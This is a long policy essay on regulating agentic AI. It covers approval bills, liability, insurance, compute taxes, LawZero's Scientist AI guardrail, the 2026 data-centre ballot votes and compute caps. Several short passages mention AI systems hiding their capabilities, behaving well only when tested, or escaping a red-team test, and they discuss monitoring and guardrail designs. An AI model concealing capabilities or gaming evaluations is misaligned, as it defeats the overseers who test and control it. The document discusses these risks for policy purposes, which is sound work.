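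The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would leave the burden of proof with the government. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's release only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. A company of Anthropic's size would be more likely to notice the maximum penalty for disobeying, which is $10 million per violation per day. The House had not moved quickly on AI bills, however. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor.

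Unlike approval requirements, shutdown bills prepare for something going wrong after a developer has built the system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. A regulator could check for this mechanism before release. But even a system with a perfect off switch can be highly agentic until someone shuts it down.

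The House version is more specific about what would trigger the emergency power. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, lists possible triggers including at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, and an attempt by an AI system to conceal its capabilities. Tom's Hardware notes that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", when testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An agent that escaped from such a test and attacked an outside company would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

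Almost all these proposals concern catastrophe or national security. A landlord's AI agent that raised thousands of rents without human approval would probably not need permission under any of them, although Warner's board might be able to write a standard for it. This limits how much the proposals could change the commercial incentives that Chan and colleagues described. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, the White House released a joint commitment with technology executives under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

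### Review times and updates

Developers keep working while a regulator reviews their products. If a capability doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of

2^(45/*d*)

during a 45-day review. When *d* is 90, that is about 1.4. At the recent pace of growth in time horizons, one doubling every 3.6 months, it is about 1.3. During a ten-month review, the FDA's usual target for a new drug, it would be almost 7.

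The figure describes the gap between the product under review, which doesn't change, and the best system its developer has built since applying. With *d* at 90, a product that had an eight-hour time horizon when the company applied would still have one on approval, but the company's newest system might have reached eleven hours.

A fixed delay doesn't necessarily slow the improvement of released models. If every model comes out 45 days late, customers see the same rate of improvement, 45 days later. The delay has a larger effect if a company has to wait for one decision before it can submit the next version. A company that updated its product every 30 days would release about twelve versions a year without review, but only about eight if each review took 45 days and it could have just one application pending at a time.

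Reviewing every update in full would delay security fixes along with new abilities. But if the regulator exempted any update that raised a product's capability by no more than 10%, seven such updates could make the product almost twice as capable as the approved version, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the last review. The FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI are a useful precedent. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and changes that stay within the approved plan don't need a new application.

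The regulator also has to decide whether to approve models or products. A model's ability to plan a cyberattack depends mostly on its training, so one test can cover many products built on it. But the product determines whether an agent asks the user before paying bills. If only training compute triggered the rule, a company could remove that step without seeking new permission from the regulator.

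Reviewing every product individually would overwhelm any regulator, because thousands of firms build agents on other companies' models. A more practical approach would be to review each frontier model for severe dangers, let most products follow standard conditions, and reserve full product review for those whose reported profile shows a risky combination of traits. Removing a required approval step from a product would count as a major change even if the model stayed the same.

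### Safety tests without clear endpoints

A drug trial usually has a clear endpoint, such as how many patients are alive after five years. AI systems do many things for many people, and nobody has an equivalent measure of whether one is safe. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell warn that a simple application of approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly. They point out that the regulated product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, that risks can spread from one system or user to others, and that several organisations may share the work of developing and deploying a system. They suggest that better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could help with some of these problems, and they do not rule approval out.

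Their objection is strongest against approving a general-purpose model as "safe" and weaker for a product with a stated use. A regulator can define an endpoint for the agent that pays bills, such as the share of forged invoices it pays. If the agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it pays fewer than one forged invoice in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. A drug trial with 3,000 patients would be large, but a company could run that many software tests in a day or so.

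These numbers are useful only if the test invoices resemble real ones, and forgers will change their methods once they know what the agent catches. The approach also fails for rare disasters, because a company can't run millions of realistic tests of whether its agent would cause a financial crisis. The FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That is a sensible question, but two competent reviewers could easily answer it differently.

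Unlike a drug, an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists a system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" among the behaviours to watch for, and calls for blind evaluations where feasible. Monitoring after release would still be necessary, as it is for drugs, whose rarer side effects often appear only when many more people take them.

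### Small companies and large ones

Requiring approval can also protect established companies from new competitors. A large developer can afford lawyers and test data, and it can keep selling its existing products while it waits. A start-up with one product and a year's cash would spend about an eighth of that year in a 45-day review.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI-related development spending over three years would have to hire an organisation for continuous independent assessment. But a small firm can also build a dangerous model, particularly as training becomes cheaper. The capability test in Warner's July bill would cover that firm, but it would also give the firm the same obligations as Google. A regulator could reduce the burden on small firms by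 charging fees in proportion to revenue and running some of the tests itself.

Fewer competitors might make products less agentic. In the model with invented figures, a company with no rivals to take business from would choose agency level 10 instead of 14. But it could also charge higher prices, and the public would depend on one company for an important technology. A designer who wants democratic control should therefore be wary of reducing competition to reduce agency.

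### Use inside the company

A company can use a model extensively before releasing it, which is the most serious gap in a rule about release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment would not cover the developer's own use. Warner's July bill likewise bases its deadline on the date the model enters commerce. Neither bill would have required permission for the OpenAI agents that attracted attention during training and evaluation in the summer of 2026.

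A slow review could even make internal use more attractive. If customers have to wait 45 days for a model, its developer can spend those days using it to write code and design the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for that purpose, but that wait would end a month before a 45-day review did.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal use and even development, but only after the Commerce Secretary had found that a catastrophe was possible and imminent.

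Following the precedent of drug law would be better than waiting for an emergency. An American company must apply to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and it can usually begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. An AI regulator could require notice before a company gave a new frontier model internet access or used it in the company's own research, and could insist on isolation and monitoring while it reviewed the plan. Researchers produce many experimental versions, so the rule would need to exempt those that run in a sealed environment. It would also require inspectors who could see what happened inside the company, because customers would not know that the company was already using the model.

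## Making more agentic systems cost more and less agentic ones pay

A government can change what it costs to sell agents instead of deciding product by product which ones may be sold. It can make companies pay for the harm their agents do, require them to carry insurance, tax computing power or automation, or spend public money on less agentic systems. Companies can still sell an agent if they expect to profit after paying these costs. How democratic the arrangement is depends largely on who sets them.

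### How large the charge should be

In the model with invented figures, each unit of agency gains a company 14, including 4 taken from rivals, and causes 6 of harm to outsiders. The company chooses an agency level of 14, although 4 would be best for society. If it expects a charge of *t* per unit, it chooses 14 − *t* instead.

| Charge the company expects per unit | Level it picks | Net result for society |
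|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | −42 |
| 3: liability for the full harm, paid half the time | 11 | −16.5 |
| 6: equal to the harm | 8 | 0 |
| 10: harm plus business taken from rivals | 4 | 8 |

The last column leaves out the charge itself, because the public gains whatever the company pays.

Economists usually recommend a charge equal to the harm, as for pollution. Here, that charge lowers the agency of the company's systems only to level 8, where society breaks even, as it would under a complete ban. The company now pays for all the damage, but it still adds agency to win customers from its rival, which doesn't benefit society. A charge of 10 corrects for both the damage and the competition for customers. If agents also bring benefits worth *g* per unit that the company can't charge for, the right charge falls to 10 − *g*.

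Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but a rough charge can still do a lot of good. In the model, a charge that is off by *e* leaves society *e*²/2 worse off than the right one would. The right charge is 10, so the loss is 50 with no charge but only 12.5 with a charge of 5. The same formula applies to charges that are too high, so a legislature that overlooked large benefits to patients could do as much damage as one that ignored large harms.

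A charge of 10 on every unit would also make the companies lose money. With both at level 4, each would pay 40 and lose 8. A government could instead charge only for agency above level 4. Both companies would still stop at level 4, and each would keep a profit of 32. But the government would need to know the best level as well as the right charge, and it would collect nothing to compensate the people the products still harm.

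### Liability for what agents do

Liability law lets courts make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. Legislators write the rules and can change them, while judges and juries decide how much each company pays. People harmed by an agent can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

The defendant has to be a person or a company, because the law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) adds that designers choose how much an agent remembers, how far it plans and how freely it uses tools. It proposes measuring how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, and applying stronger oversight the more it does so.

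American legislators disagree about whether AI developers should face more liability or less. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has stopped anyone who develops or uses AI from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers over defective AI systems as they can sue the makers of other products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over tools for professionals such as doctors if they published certain information about their models.

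Courts have mostly had to apply older laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let job applicants argue that Workday, whose software screens applications, was liable as the employers' agent in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. In May 2025, the judge allowed age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser agent that shops for its users, alleging that Perplexity had disguised it as an ordinary browser. Neither dispute is about who pays when an agent makes an expensive mistake while doing what its user asked.

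In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made such cases easier to win. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, who was steering the text through the European Parliament, objected, but Parliament can't revive it alone because only the Commission can propose such laws.

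A separate EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It makes producers pay for injuries, property damage and lost data without proof of fault. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a tenant who paid too much rent because of a landlord's AI agent couldn't claim compensation under it.

Even under a good liability rule, companies pay too little if victims rarely collect. Victims may not know that an agent was involved, or may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. To make up for this, damages have to equal the desired charge divided by the chance that the company has to pay. If companies pay half the time, reaching level 4 would take damages of 20 per unit, more than three times the harm.

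Class actions can help people recover small losses. In 2025, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims about rent-setting software from RealPage. The tenants sued under competition law, accusing the landlords of coordinating rents through the software. But an agent that raised rents for a single landlord might break no law.

Victims may also be unable to show which agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called an "A-corp" that would let courts identify agents. The paper argues that penalties can work on software that can't be frightened, because an agent doesn't need feelings to behave in ways that tend to bring about a goal. Lawmakers would still have to make sure that each A-corp had enough money to compensate victims.

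Large companies can also owe more in damages than they have. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a court could seize $50 billion from its developer. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, or 5% of the harm. In the model, the same reduction would shrink a charge of 6 to 0.3, and the company would pick level 13.7.

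Some harms have no workable price. Courts can set damages for lost wages and even deaths, but nobody could collect them for human extinction, and money can't undo an election won by using agents to deceive voters. A government that takes these risks seriously has to be able to stop a product before it causes harm.

Exempting less agentic products could make liability more effective for harms that courts can price. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. More limited systems would get "safe harbors" from it. Suppose the law exempts products up to level 4 and charges more agentic ones 6 for every unit, including the first four. A company at level 4 earns 48, before subtracting what its rival takes. The most it can earn above level 4 is 32, at level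 8. So it stays at level 4, the best level for society, even though the charge covers only the harm.

This result depends on reliable courts. If the company expected to pay for less than about 70% of the harm, it would earn more by crossing the line. The exemption would also leave people harmed by level-4 products without compensation. Aguirre's line depends on generality as well as autonomy, so an agent that only sets rents might be exempt even if no landlord checked its decisions.

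### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would compensate victims, as it does for car accidents, and would charge companies before anything went wrong. It would change what they build only if the premium depended on the product. In the model, a flat premium leaves the company at level 14, while a premium of 6 per unit brings it down to 8. An insurer would have to inspect the agent to set such a premium, and might offer a discount if the agent needed approval before making large payments.

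Insurers have been trying to avoid these risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers normally rely on most customers not making a claim in any given year, but one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

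Insurance exclusions already make agents more expensive to use, because businesses must bear the uncovered risk themselves. If the law also required insurance, private underwriters could keep a product off the market by all refusing to cover it. Of the four instruments, insurance therefore gives the public the least direct say over the price, although a legislature can decide who must buy cover and how much.

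A legislature can also decide who pays when damage exceeds private insurance. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion. The cap makes the risk insurable, but the public pays for any damage above it. A similar cap for AI would weaken the incentive to build less agentic systems where the possible harm is greatest.

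### Taxes on computing and automation

Legislators have the most direct control over a tax, since they vote on the rate and can change it in a later budget. Choosing what to tax is difficult because there is no agreed unit for measuring agency.

A tax on the compute used to run models would fall heavily on agents that work for hours. But it would also fall on a long medical simulation that takes no action in the world, and it would give companies no reason to keep approval steps. A tax on automation would charge companies for replacing workers, even with machines that aren't agentic, such as self-checkouts. A tax on each unapproved payment, deletion or outside message by an agent would be better targeted, though companies might respond by adding approval buttons that people click without reading.

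Most proposals so far are meant to share the profits of AI, not to change its design. In May 2025, Amodei suggested in an interview with Axios that the government might take about 3% of the revenue companies earn from their AI systems. In the model, a 3% tax would move the company from level 14 to about 13.6, and reaching level 4 would take a 71% tax. In October 2025, a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff recommended a "robot tax" on large corporations. Meanwhile, a federal law passed that July encourages investment in computing by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the first year.

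*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, an agenda from the advocacy group One Project, combines levies on automation with a public dividend from AI's productivity gains. Residents would decide how to spend the dividend through participatory budgeting, which more than 10,000 cities have tried. Porto Alegre in Brazil used it for three decades to allocate up to $160 million a year. Residents would have real power over the money, but they could also have a reason to want more automation, because it would increase their dividend.

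### Public money for less agentic systems

Governments can also pay companies to limit how agentic their systems are. In the model, a payment of 10 for each unit below level 14 would bring a company down to level 4. But this would cost taxpayers 100 per company, and other firms might threaten to build very agentic products to collect the payment. Paying for useful products that are less agentic avoids this problem.

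Governments can help make less agentic AI systems profitable by buying them. A public health service, for example, could buy only systems that suggest treatments and leave prescribing to doctors. One Project calls for "democratic procurement", in which public institutions commission AI for goals the public has chosen. Elected representatives would normally approve the budget, but officials would write the specifications, so the public would need a say in those too. Governments can also use their buying power to favor fewer restrictions. One Project points out that the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to remove safeguards.

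The other way is to fund development directly. The largest recent example is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, an alternative to agents. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By August 2025, it had raised more than $35 million, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

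In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed much more public money, up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The grant is large for a research group, but Anthropic spent about that much every day in the third quarter of 2026.

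Voters in Canada and Germany can replace the governments that approved the grant, but they don't decide what LawZero builds. LawZero chose a non-profit structure to insulate itself from "market and government pressures", according to Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This structure may protect its research from a minister who wants quick commercial results, but it also limits democratic control. A parliament could keep some influence, without directing the science, by setting public goals and paying in stages.

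### How Scientist AI separates explaining from acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. It proposes a Scientist AI that would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act on the world only by answering questions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A researcher could ask whether a drug would shrink a tumour, get a probability with reasons, and then decide whether to run the experiment.

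Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a more detailed version with three stages:

1. Preparing the data. Software separates facts from claims. If an advertisement says that a fund can't lose money, the data record only that the advertisement made this claim. The system then has to explain why someone would write it, and doesn't learn to repeat it.
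2. Training. The system learns to give probabilities that fit a fixed set of data. Training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no incentive to steer them.
3. Use. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the predictions. A guardrail blocks an answer or action if it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount.

The guardrail could also check other companies' agents. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice, and Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance of serious loss if it pays and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. Paying would multiply the odds of serious loss by about 20, so a guardrail that allows only a tenfold increase would block the payment. A legislature or regulator could set that limit instead of the developer.

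The 2026 paper also argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are very rare among all possible predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. In a simplified example, ten independent errors with a one-in-ten chance each would all occur together once in ten billion times. Errors with a common cause could coincide far more often, so the argument depends heavily on its assumptions about training. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

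Nobody has yet shown that the full design works. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the system might be more capable than today's models. Wiblin doubted this because AI companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that the companies hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were too focused on short-term competition to try a different method. A frontier model would cost billions of dollars, far more than the two governments have committed.

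### Whether users would add the agency back

Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent without retraining it. Other software would repeatedly query it about what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, and feed the results into the next query. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly pointed out that a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player once someone uses its ratings to choose moves. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, warns that even an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it.

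Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but they accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and treaties. A guardrail protects the public only while the operator keeps it on, and a government can't easily check whether it is on when the machines are private.

LawZero also intends to build agents itself. Bengio told Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that the next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI with similar safety guarantees. It would choose actions using the predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely. If this works, Canada and Germany will have paid for safer agents. That would reduce *h*, the harm to outsiders, but wouldn't necessarily make products less agentic.

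Aguirre wants society to stop earlier. He argues for "Tool AI" that may be very capable but never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks such tools could speed up science and improve medicine and education while people remained in charge, and that most people want those benefits without machines that replace them. He would allow more independent systems only after humanity as a whole has deliberately chosen them. He proposes public and non-profit development to help provide the tools, and strict liability for the systems he wants to discourage.

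*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that long predates today's agents, argues that the market will keep undermining any choice to favor less agentic systems. If human checking takes half of a process's time, even an infinitely fast tool can only double the speed of the process, so a competitor that removes the human will win. It adds that systems that can act also learn better, because they can choose what data to collect. Sales of coding agents support the economic argument. The claim about learning is harder to judge while Scientist AI remains largely untested.

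According to the essay, regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but the pressure toward agents will probably continue. Public money for tools would relieve only part of that pressure. Suppose a good public tool cut what customers would pay for each extra unit of agency from 10 to 6. The company would then choose agency level 10 instead of 14, but it would still ignore the harm to outsiders and take business from its rival. Only a charge on agents would change that, and it would have to stay in place as long as agents remained more profitable than tools.

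## Limiting computing power and data

Anyone who builds an agentic system needs computers to train and run it and data to train it on, and outsiders have some control over both. Data centres need land, electricity and permits. In the United States, town councils and utility regulators that already answer to voters make many of the decisions about whether to provide them. Training data is largely text, images and code made by people outside the company building the system. A town can refuse a permit, or an author a licence, without anyone having to agree on how to measure agency.

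Chan and colleagues hoped that control over computing power and data would restrain agency, but every kind of AI system uses both. Restricting them makes AI in general slower or more expensive to build, and the effect on agents depends on how companies use what they still have.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The rest were in California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Citizens initiated more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of the 41, according to a Ballotpedia count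 cited in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

The measures did quite different things. Most of the examples below come from Rogelberg (2026), *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*; Schulz (2026), *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*; and Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*.

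| Type of measure | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sites using 25 megawatts or more | Sunbury, Ohio | Passed |
| Outright ban | Urbana, Ohio | Passed |
| Four referendums on rezoning land for a data centre | Wilmington, Ohio | About 80% against rezoning |
| Noise limits and financial guarantees before tax breaks | Perry, Ohio | Passed with more than 87% |
| Voter approval for projects above $450 million on one site | Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed with 63% |
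| Advisory question on approving AI data centres | Joliet, Illinois | Nearly 80% against |
| Advisory question on a moratorium | Bloomington, Illinois | 77.5% in favour |
| Independent review and a public hearing for large projects | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected, 325 votes to 105 |

Ballotpedia counted five outright bans, in California, Florida and Ohio, and twelve partial bans. Trapnell lists seven outright bans, with five in Ohio and one each in California and Florida. Some of the Ohio bans may cover only large sites, which would explain the difference. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) names five Ohio communities, including Sunbury and Urbana, where restrictions won more than 70% of the vote.

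The Wisconsin rule applies only to undeveloped land at a former General Motors site, according to the wording in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, although Trapnell describes it as covering any development that costs more than $450 million. The Illinois votes in the table were weaker still, because the councils can ignore them.

The measure defeated in Harwood would have left the town's existing multibillion-dollar project alone, so the result may not show enthusiasm for data centres. The mayor objected that reviewing large projects would cost too much for a town of that size. Residents who supported the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

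Voters elsewhere mostly objected to data centres' effects on people living nearby. Trapnell mentions water and electricity use, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. When Gallup asked people who opposed a data centre in their area for their reasons, half cited the drain on resources such as water and energy, 22% the quality of life, and one in five higher costs, according to Semafor's *data centers are wildly unpopular poll shows*. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that another 16% mentioned noise and other pollution. These objections apply whether a data centre runs agents, chatbots or a film-streaming service.

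Some voters also wanted more say. Stephanie Justice, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Schulz that people were "tired of being cut out" and of learning about projects long after the fact. This is a demand for democratic control over what companies build in a town, but not over the software they develop.

### What a 25-megawatt cap still allows

A short calculation shows how much AI a site can run under the Ohio caps. Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The server contains eight H100 accelerators, chips designed for AI, so each accelerator needs about 1.275 kilowatts with its share of the server. Cooling and other equipment need power too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) measures only the power available to the computers, but Epoch AI also estimates that the 99 sites it tracks have 15.7 gigawatts for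 computers and 20.4 gigawatts in total, a ratio of 1.3. A site with 25,000 kilowatts could therefore run about

25,000 ÷ 1.3 ÷ 1.275 ≈ 15,000 accelerators

Overheads vary between 20% and 50%, which would put the number between 13,000 and 16,000.

Amazon runs the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking, in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic. In November 2026, the site had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, 54 times the 19 megawatts that a capped site would have left after cooling. So the cap rules out anything like a current frontier site.

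The cap doesn't rule out training a large model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s. If each accelerator performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 40% of its peak speed, 15,000 of them would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days. They would reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws, in a little over six months. That would be very slow for a frontier developer in a race, but newer accelerators do more work per watt, so a cap in megawatts permits more computing every year.

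A capped site could also be used entirely to run agents that a company had trained elsewhere. Voters may get the lower noise and power bills they wanted, but the cap does not limit how agentic those systems are.

### Whether the projects move elsewhere

After the Janesville vote, a Milwaukee business group warned that developers have "choices about where they invest" and could go elsewhere if a referendum were required. The group opposed the measure, so it had reason to exaggerate, but it was right that almost no American communities hold such votes. Developers may not have to go far. Rogelberg notes that Trenton's ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby.

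Some towns also want the investment. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was on financing, not on whether to build (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Clarksville was unusual, since restrictions had won 46 of the year's 47 measures by 13 November, but a developer needs only a few willing towns.

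Projects already under way often survive. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a rule requiring a public vote on large tax-incentive districts, but Oracle's $15 billion campus there is still being built. In November, Ashville, Ohio, voted to block a campus after construction had started. Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres in June by 86% to 14%, stopping at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Banning a nearly finished project costs the developer much more than banning a proposal, and makes the next developer more careful about where to start.

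Moving a project becomes harder as restrictions spread. Ohio already has more than 125 local moratoria. MultiState reports that Maine's governor vetoed a statewide one, but Ruddock writes that her successor and Georgia's governor-elect both want to pause construction. If several large states paused construction together, developers would have to look for sites further away, perhaps abroad. Epoch AI's list already includes sites in Malaysia, and American voters would have no control over a project that moved there.

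Companies can also split a project across sites, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres. A developer might connect sites that each stay below 25 megawatts, but it would need about 54 of them to match New Carlisle, and the links would add cost and slow the work. Mandan, North Dakota, votes this month on a measure that partly addresses this by adding up the demand of all the data centres in the city's territory, though it can't count sites in neighbouring towns.

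Delay may be the most realistic effect of limiting data centre construction. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, stopping all construction for six months would leave the largest site with about 55% of the capacity it would otherwise have had. The six-month moratorium that Hollis, Maine, considers on 8 December would have almost no effect on the largest site's capacity, because it could delay only projects in the town.

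### Compute caps and usage tracking

A national cap on compute would avoid some of these problems because it would apply wherever a company put its machines. It could limit the total number of operations a developer uses to train one model. To enforce it, a regulator would have to know who owns large numbers of accelerators and what they use them for.

Shavit (2023), one of the sources Chan and colleagues cite, describes how that could work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

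1. A registry follows specialised chips from the factory to their owners, so that nobody can secretly assemble a large cluster.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a snapshot of the weights of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a detailed record of the training run.
4. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the record.

If an inspector finds a snapshot that no declared training run could have produced, that is evidence of a hidden run. Inspectors need to check only a sample of chips, because a very large run uses thousands of them for weeks and even a small sample would probably include some of those.

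The same monitoring could reveal trade secrets or let a government watch what people compute. Shavit's design is meant to confirm facts about a training run without giving inspectors the data or the model. A cruder system that collected records of cloud customers' activity could expose a hospital's records or a newspaper's investigation. Citizens who want control over AI companies would have good reason to object if that control came with surveillance of themselves.

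The United States briefly had a much simpler rule. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips. A 25-megawatt site would have had about a seventh of that computing power. Epoch AI dates the first site large enough to require reporting to September 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the order.

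Even a perfectly enforced cap on training would be a poor limit on agency. Software around a model can give it a browser, a memory and a loop that keeps it working toward a goal, all without further training. Further training can also add a lot of ability with little extra computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model and about 147,000 more, or roughly 5%, to turn it into R1, which reasons through problems in many steps.

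Laws differ in how they treat such additions. California's SB 53 adds later training to the compute of the original run, so a company that builds on a large model must count the compute already used to train it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. An addition on the scale of R1 would fall far below that threshold.

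Later training can take a lot of compute. xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much compute on Grok 4's reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, as on its initial training. If frontier developers need that much reinforcement learning to produce the best agents, a compute cap that counts all training would slow them down. It would do much less to slow companies that later copy the results with better methods.

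Running agents takes a great deal of compute, so a shortage of data centres would raise their cost. But when capacity runs short, a company chooses which customers to serve, and it will normally choose those who pay most. Suppose a company wants to use 60 units of compute for agents and 80 for chatbots, and earns three times as much per unit from agents. Under a cap of 100 units, it would cut 40 units from chatbots and none from agents. It would start cutting back on agents only if the cap fell below 60. If chatbots earned more per unit instead, the company would cut agents first. The effect of a general shortage therefore depends on prices that the public doesn't set.

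A more precise rule would directly restrict long, unsupervised runs by limiting how much compute an agent may use before a person reviews its work. Providers already meter usage for billing, so inspectors could check compliance without reading what customers wrote. Regulators would need to tighten the limit regularly as models became more efficient, and the rule would not reach people running downloaded models on their own machines.

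### Who would hold the training data

Chan and colleagues had good reason in 2023 to think that control over data could matter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers use compute most efficiently when they increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The compute needed for a training run is roughly proportional to their product, so the amount of compute a developer can use efficiently grows with the square of the data available.

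Under this rule, collective refusal is more effective than individual refusal. Withholding 5% of the data shrinks the largest efficient training run by about 10%, since 0.95² is about 0.90, while withholding half shrinks it by 75%. One novelist's refusal has no measurable effect, but an organisation representing half of all writers would have real bargaining power, as long as the developer couldn't find other data.

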